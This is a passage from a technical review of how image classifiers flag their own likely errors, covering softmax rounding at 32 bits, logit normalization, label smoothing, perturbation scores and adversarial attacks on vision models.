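When m is above about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the MSP to exactly 1, so all such predictions tie. The limit is about 8 for 16-bit numbers and 37 for 64-bit numbers.

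Confident classifiers pass the 32-bit limit often. Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect for the vision transformer in FD-Shifts, with the AUROC for errors on familiar images:

| Data | Share of MSPs rounded to 1 at 32 bits | AUROC, 32 bits | AUROC, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| BREEDS | 53% | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| SVHN | 47% | 0.836 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 0.901 | 0.903 |
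| iWildCam | 15% | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| CAMELYON | 15% | 0.964 | 0.964 |

Rounding does not lower the AUROC if all the predictions it affects are correct, which may be why the AUROC hardly changed on the last three data sets. The convolutional networks were less confident, and 32-bit rounding lowered their AUROC by less than 0.001 on every data set.

Rounding alone could have reversed some of the main FD-Shifts results. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's MSP had an AURC (times 1,000) of 0.95 at 64 bits and 3.48 at 32 bits, while Mahalanobis distance scored 1.48. On BREEDS, MSP's AURC rose from 1.89 to 4.56, while maximum logit scored 3.49. A researcher who used the default 32-bit softmax would have concluded that a novelty score detected errors better on both data sets. Jaeger and colleagues warn that the same problem affects any study that uses MSP from a vision transformer as its baseline, including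 studies of OOD detection.

They recommend converting the logits to 64 bits or dividing them by a temperature before computing the softmax. Converting to 64 bits preserves the MSP ranking, but a temperature can change the order of some predictions. An engineer can also use m as the score, since it ranks predictions in the same order as MSP and has no upper limit.

### Repairing a classifier's confidence

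Some classifiers produce logits whose MSP ranks errors badly at any precision. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, studied 84 ImageNet classifiers from public collections. For one of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, the error rate among the kept predictions never fell below 5%, however high the threshold. At low coverage, the error rate rose as the system kept fewer predictions, so the most confident predictions were not the most reliable.

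Cattelan and Silva then computed a different confidence score from the same logits, which let the system keep 55.3% of its predictions at an error rate of 2%. A large vision transformer, one of the best classifiers at ranking its errors, kept 61.9% at that error rate without this change.

They adjusted the logits in two ways. The first divides them by a temperature, as engineers often do for calibration. But calibration normally uses the temperature with the lowest log-loss, while Cattelan and Silva chose the one with the lowest AURC on labeled images set aside for the purpose. The second method normalizes the logits and takes the largest one as the score:

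score = (largest logit − mean logit) / length of (logits − mean logit)

The length is a p-norm, computed by raising the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. With p = 2, this is the ordinary length of a vector. Cattelan and Silva chose p using the same held-out images.

The earlier images A, B and C, whose logits all have a mean of 0, show what normalization does. With p = 2, the scores are:

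| Image | Logits | Maximum logit | Normalized maximum logit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 5, −11 | 6 | 0.44 | 0.731 |
| B | 4, −2, −2 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.995 |
| C | 6, −3, −3 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.9998 |

After normalization, the doubtful image A ranks last, as it does with MSP. B and C tie because C's logits are 1.5 times B's, and the normalized score doesn't depend on the logits' overall size.

The best repair in this study uses a maximum logit, but this does not show that novelty scores are good at detecting errors. Maximum logit detects OOD inputs well because familiar inputs tend to have larger logits, and normalization removes that information. The normalized score instead measures how far the top class stands out from the others, as MSP does. Losing the information about logit size may also make the repaired score worse than plain maximum logit at detecting new classes.

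Normalization reduced an accuracy-corrected version of AURC by up to 62% and needed at most one labeled image per class. After normalization, a classifier's performance with a reject option depended almost entirely on its accuracy. The methods that helped on ordinary ImageNet images also helped under distribution shift.

The repair does little for a classifier whose softmax already ranks errors well. Temperature scaling barely helped Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR networks, and it didn't change the average AUROC of Kalita and Singh's frozen networks.

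Some training methods give a classifier a separate output that indicates when it should abstain. Cattelan and Silva also cite Feng and colleagues, who got better results from several leading methods of this kind when they ignored that output after training and used MSP instead.

### How label smoothing damages the ranking

Label smoothing may be one cause of the bad rankings in public classifiers. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) looked at the models that had done unexpectedly badly in earlier comparisons and found that many had been trained with it. Because label smoothing tends to raise accuracy, developers of ImageNet classifiers use it so routinely that some papers don't mention it.

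Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They changed only the strength of label smoothing between runs. Smoothing sometimes slightly lowered the error rate when the system kept all its predictions, but as the system kept fewer, the error rate soon became higher than with ordinary training. Stronger smoothing made this worse. To keep the error rate on ImageNet at or below 1%, every network trained with label smoothing had to reject almost all its predictions.

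In one street scene, the network trained with smoothing labeled part of a sidewalk as road with extremely high confidence. The ordinary network made the same mistake with much lower confidence, so a threshold could have caught it.

The gradients of the training loss suggest why this happens. With K classes and smoothing strength α, the target is 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for each of the others. Compared with ordinary training, this pushes the logit of the correct class down by an extra α × (1 − 1/K) and pushes each of the others up by α/K. If the network's prediction is wrong with probability e, the extra downward push on the predicted class averages

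α × (1 − e − 1/K)

If α is 0.1 and there are 1,000 classes, label smoothing adds a downward push of 0.095 on the largest logit for a prediction that is right 95% of the time, and 0.040 for one that is right 40% of the time. It therefore holds down the largest logit most for the predictions most likely to be right. This can change the ranking because, as Xia and colleagues point out, real networks fit some parts of the data much better than others.

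Logit normalization largely undid the damage in their tests. They explain that after label smoothing, errors tend to have top logits that are too large compared with those of correct predictions, and logit normalization lowers the confidence of predictions with a large top logit.

By the same argument, label smoothing should also hurt maximum logit and energy, because both depend directly on the size of the top logit. DeiT's standard training recipe includes label smoothing, which may partly explain why both scores did so badly in the mixed tests on ImageNet. Xia and colleagues also found that OOD detection scores did poorly at rejecting errors. So if MSP is damaged, it makes more sense to repair the softmax score or change the training than to switch to a novelty score.

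A change in class frequencies between the training and test data can also make the softmax probabilities inaccurate. In the OCTMNIST retinal scans that Kalita and Singh used, one disease, drusen, makes up 8% of the training images and 25% of the test images, and the networks rarely predicted it. The standard correction adds log(test share / training share) to each class's logit. It raised the proportion of drusen scans that the networks recognized from 14% to 53%. The correction improves the predictions, but the corrected MSP won't necessarily rank the remaining errors better.

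### When small changes to an image reveal errors

Kalita and Singh's perturbation score measures how stable a prediction is when the image changes slightly. It detected errors on clean images less well than MSP. Their analysis explains why and predicts when such a score could do better.

For a small edit to change the prediction, another class has to overtake the top one. If d is the length of the vector of changes in the logits, this can happen only when

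largest logit − second-largest logit ≤ √2 × d

For the logits 3, 1 and 0, the gap is 2. The smallest change that closes it lowers the first logit by 1 and raises the second by 1. This change has length √2, so the right-hand side is exactly 2.

Whether a prediction flips therefore depends on the gap, which the original output already contains, and on how far the edit moves the logits. The edits can add information only if they move the logits of wrong predictions further than those of right predictions with the same gap. Kalita and Singh compared images with similar gaps and found that the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515, barely better than guessing. On clean images, the perturbation score mostly duplicated information already in the softmax output, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

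The argument fails when something has corrupted the original output. Kalita and Singh tested 14 CIFAR-10 networks on images with 19 kinds of corruption. Across all corruptions, the perturbation score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.828, slightly below MSP's 0.835. But on the four kinds of random noise, the perturbation score beat the gap between the top two logits, which was about as good as MSP on clean images, by 0.05 to 0.11. Noise made the networks overconfident, with an average confidence 38 percentage points above their accuracy.

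Blurring was the most useful edit for noisy images. A score based only on blur reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the gap. Blur removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. On images that were already blurred, the full perturbation score did about 0.04 worse than the gap.

Kalita and Singh trained a small model to combine the perturbation measurements with the softmax output. The AUROC on noisy images rose by 0.13 when they trained the model on labeled examples of the same noise, but the gain was less than 0.01 when they used clean images or other families of corruption instead. Such a score can help an engineer who expects noisy images, but it offers little protection against a shift that nobody anticipated.

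These results limit the finding that MSP is the best score under covariate shift. FD-Shifts averaged its results over 15 kinds of corruption, which could have hidden a few exceptions. The results here still do not support energy, which had a lower AUROC than MSP (0.767 compared with 0.815) in a separate test with six kinds of corruption on the frozen networks.

### Adversarial attacks

MSP fails completely when someone alters images to fool the classifier. Kalita and Singh used a standard attack that changes each pixel by a small amount in whatever direction makes the correct class less likely. The AUROC for separating original from attacked images was as follows, for three limits on the change, where pixel values run from 0 to 255:

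| Score | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Energy | 0.366 | 0.106 | 0.022 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Perturbation score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Movement of the features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The attack makes the network very confident in a wrong class, so MSP and energy rank the attacked images above the originals. The last score in the table measures how far the features move under the same small edits, and it did best at every attack strength. Mahalanobis distance also worked much better than MSP. In a related test on four of the networks, the attack changed 98% of predictions when it could alter each pixel by up to 4. At that strength, detecting an attacked image is almost the same as detecting an error, so a novelty score probably catches errors better than MSP.

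This exception depends on the attacker ignoring the detector. Kalita and Singh also tested an attack that tries to keep the wrong prediction stable under small edits. With pixel changes of up to 4, the perturbation score's AUROC for spotting attacked images fell to 0.09, but the attack changed only 6% of predictions. The attacker could fool the classifier or the detector, but rarely both. They tried only this kind of adaptive attack, against the perturbation score, and don't claim that the score would withstand stronger ones.
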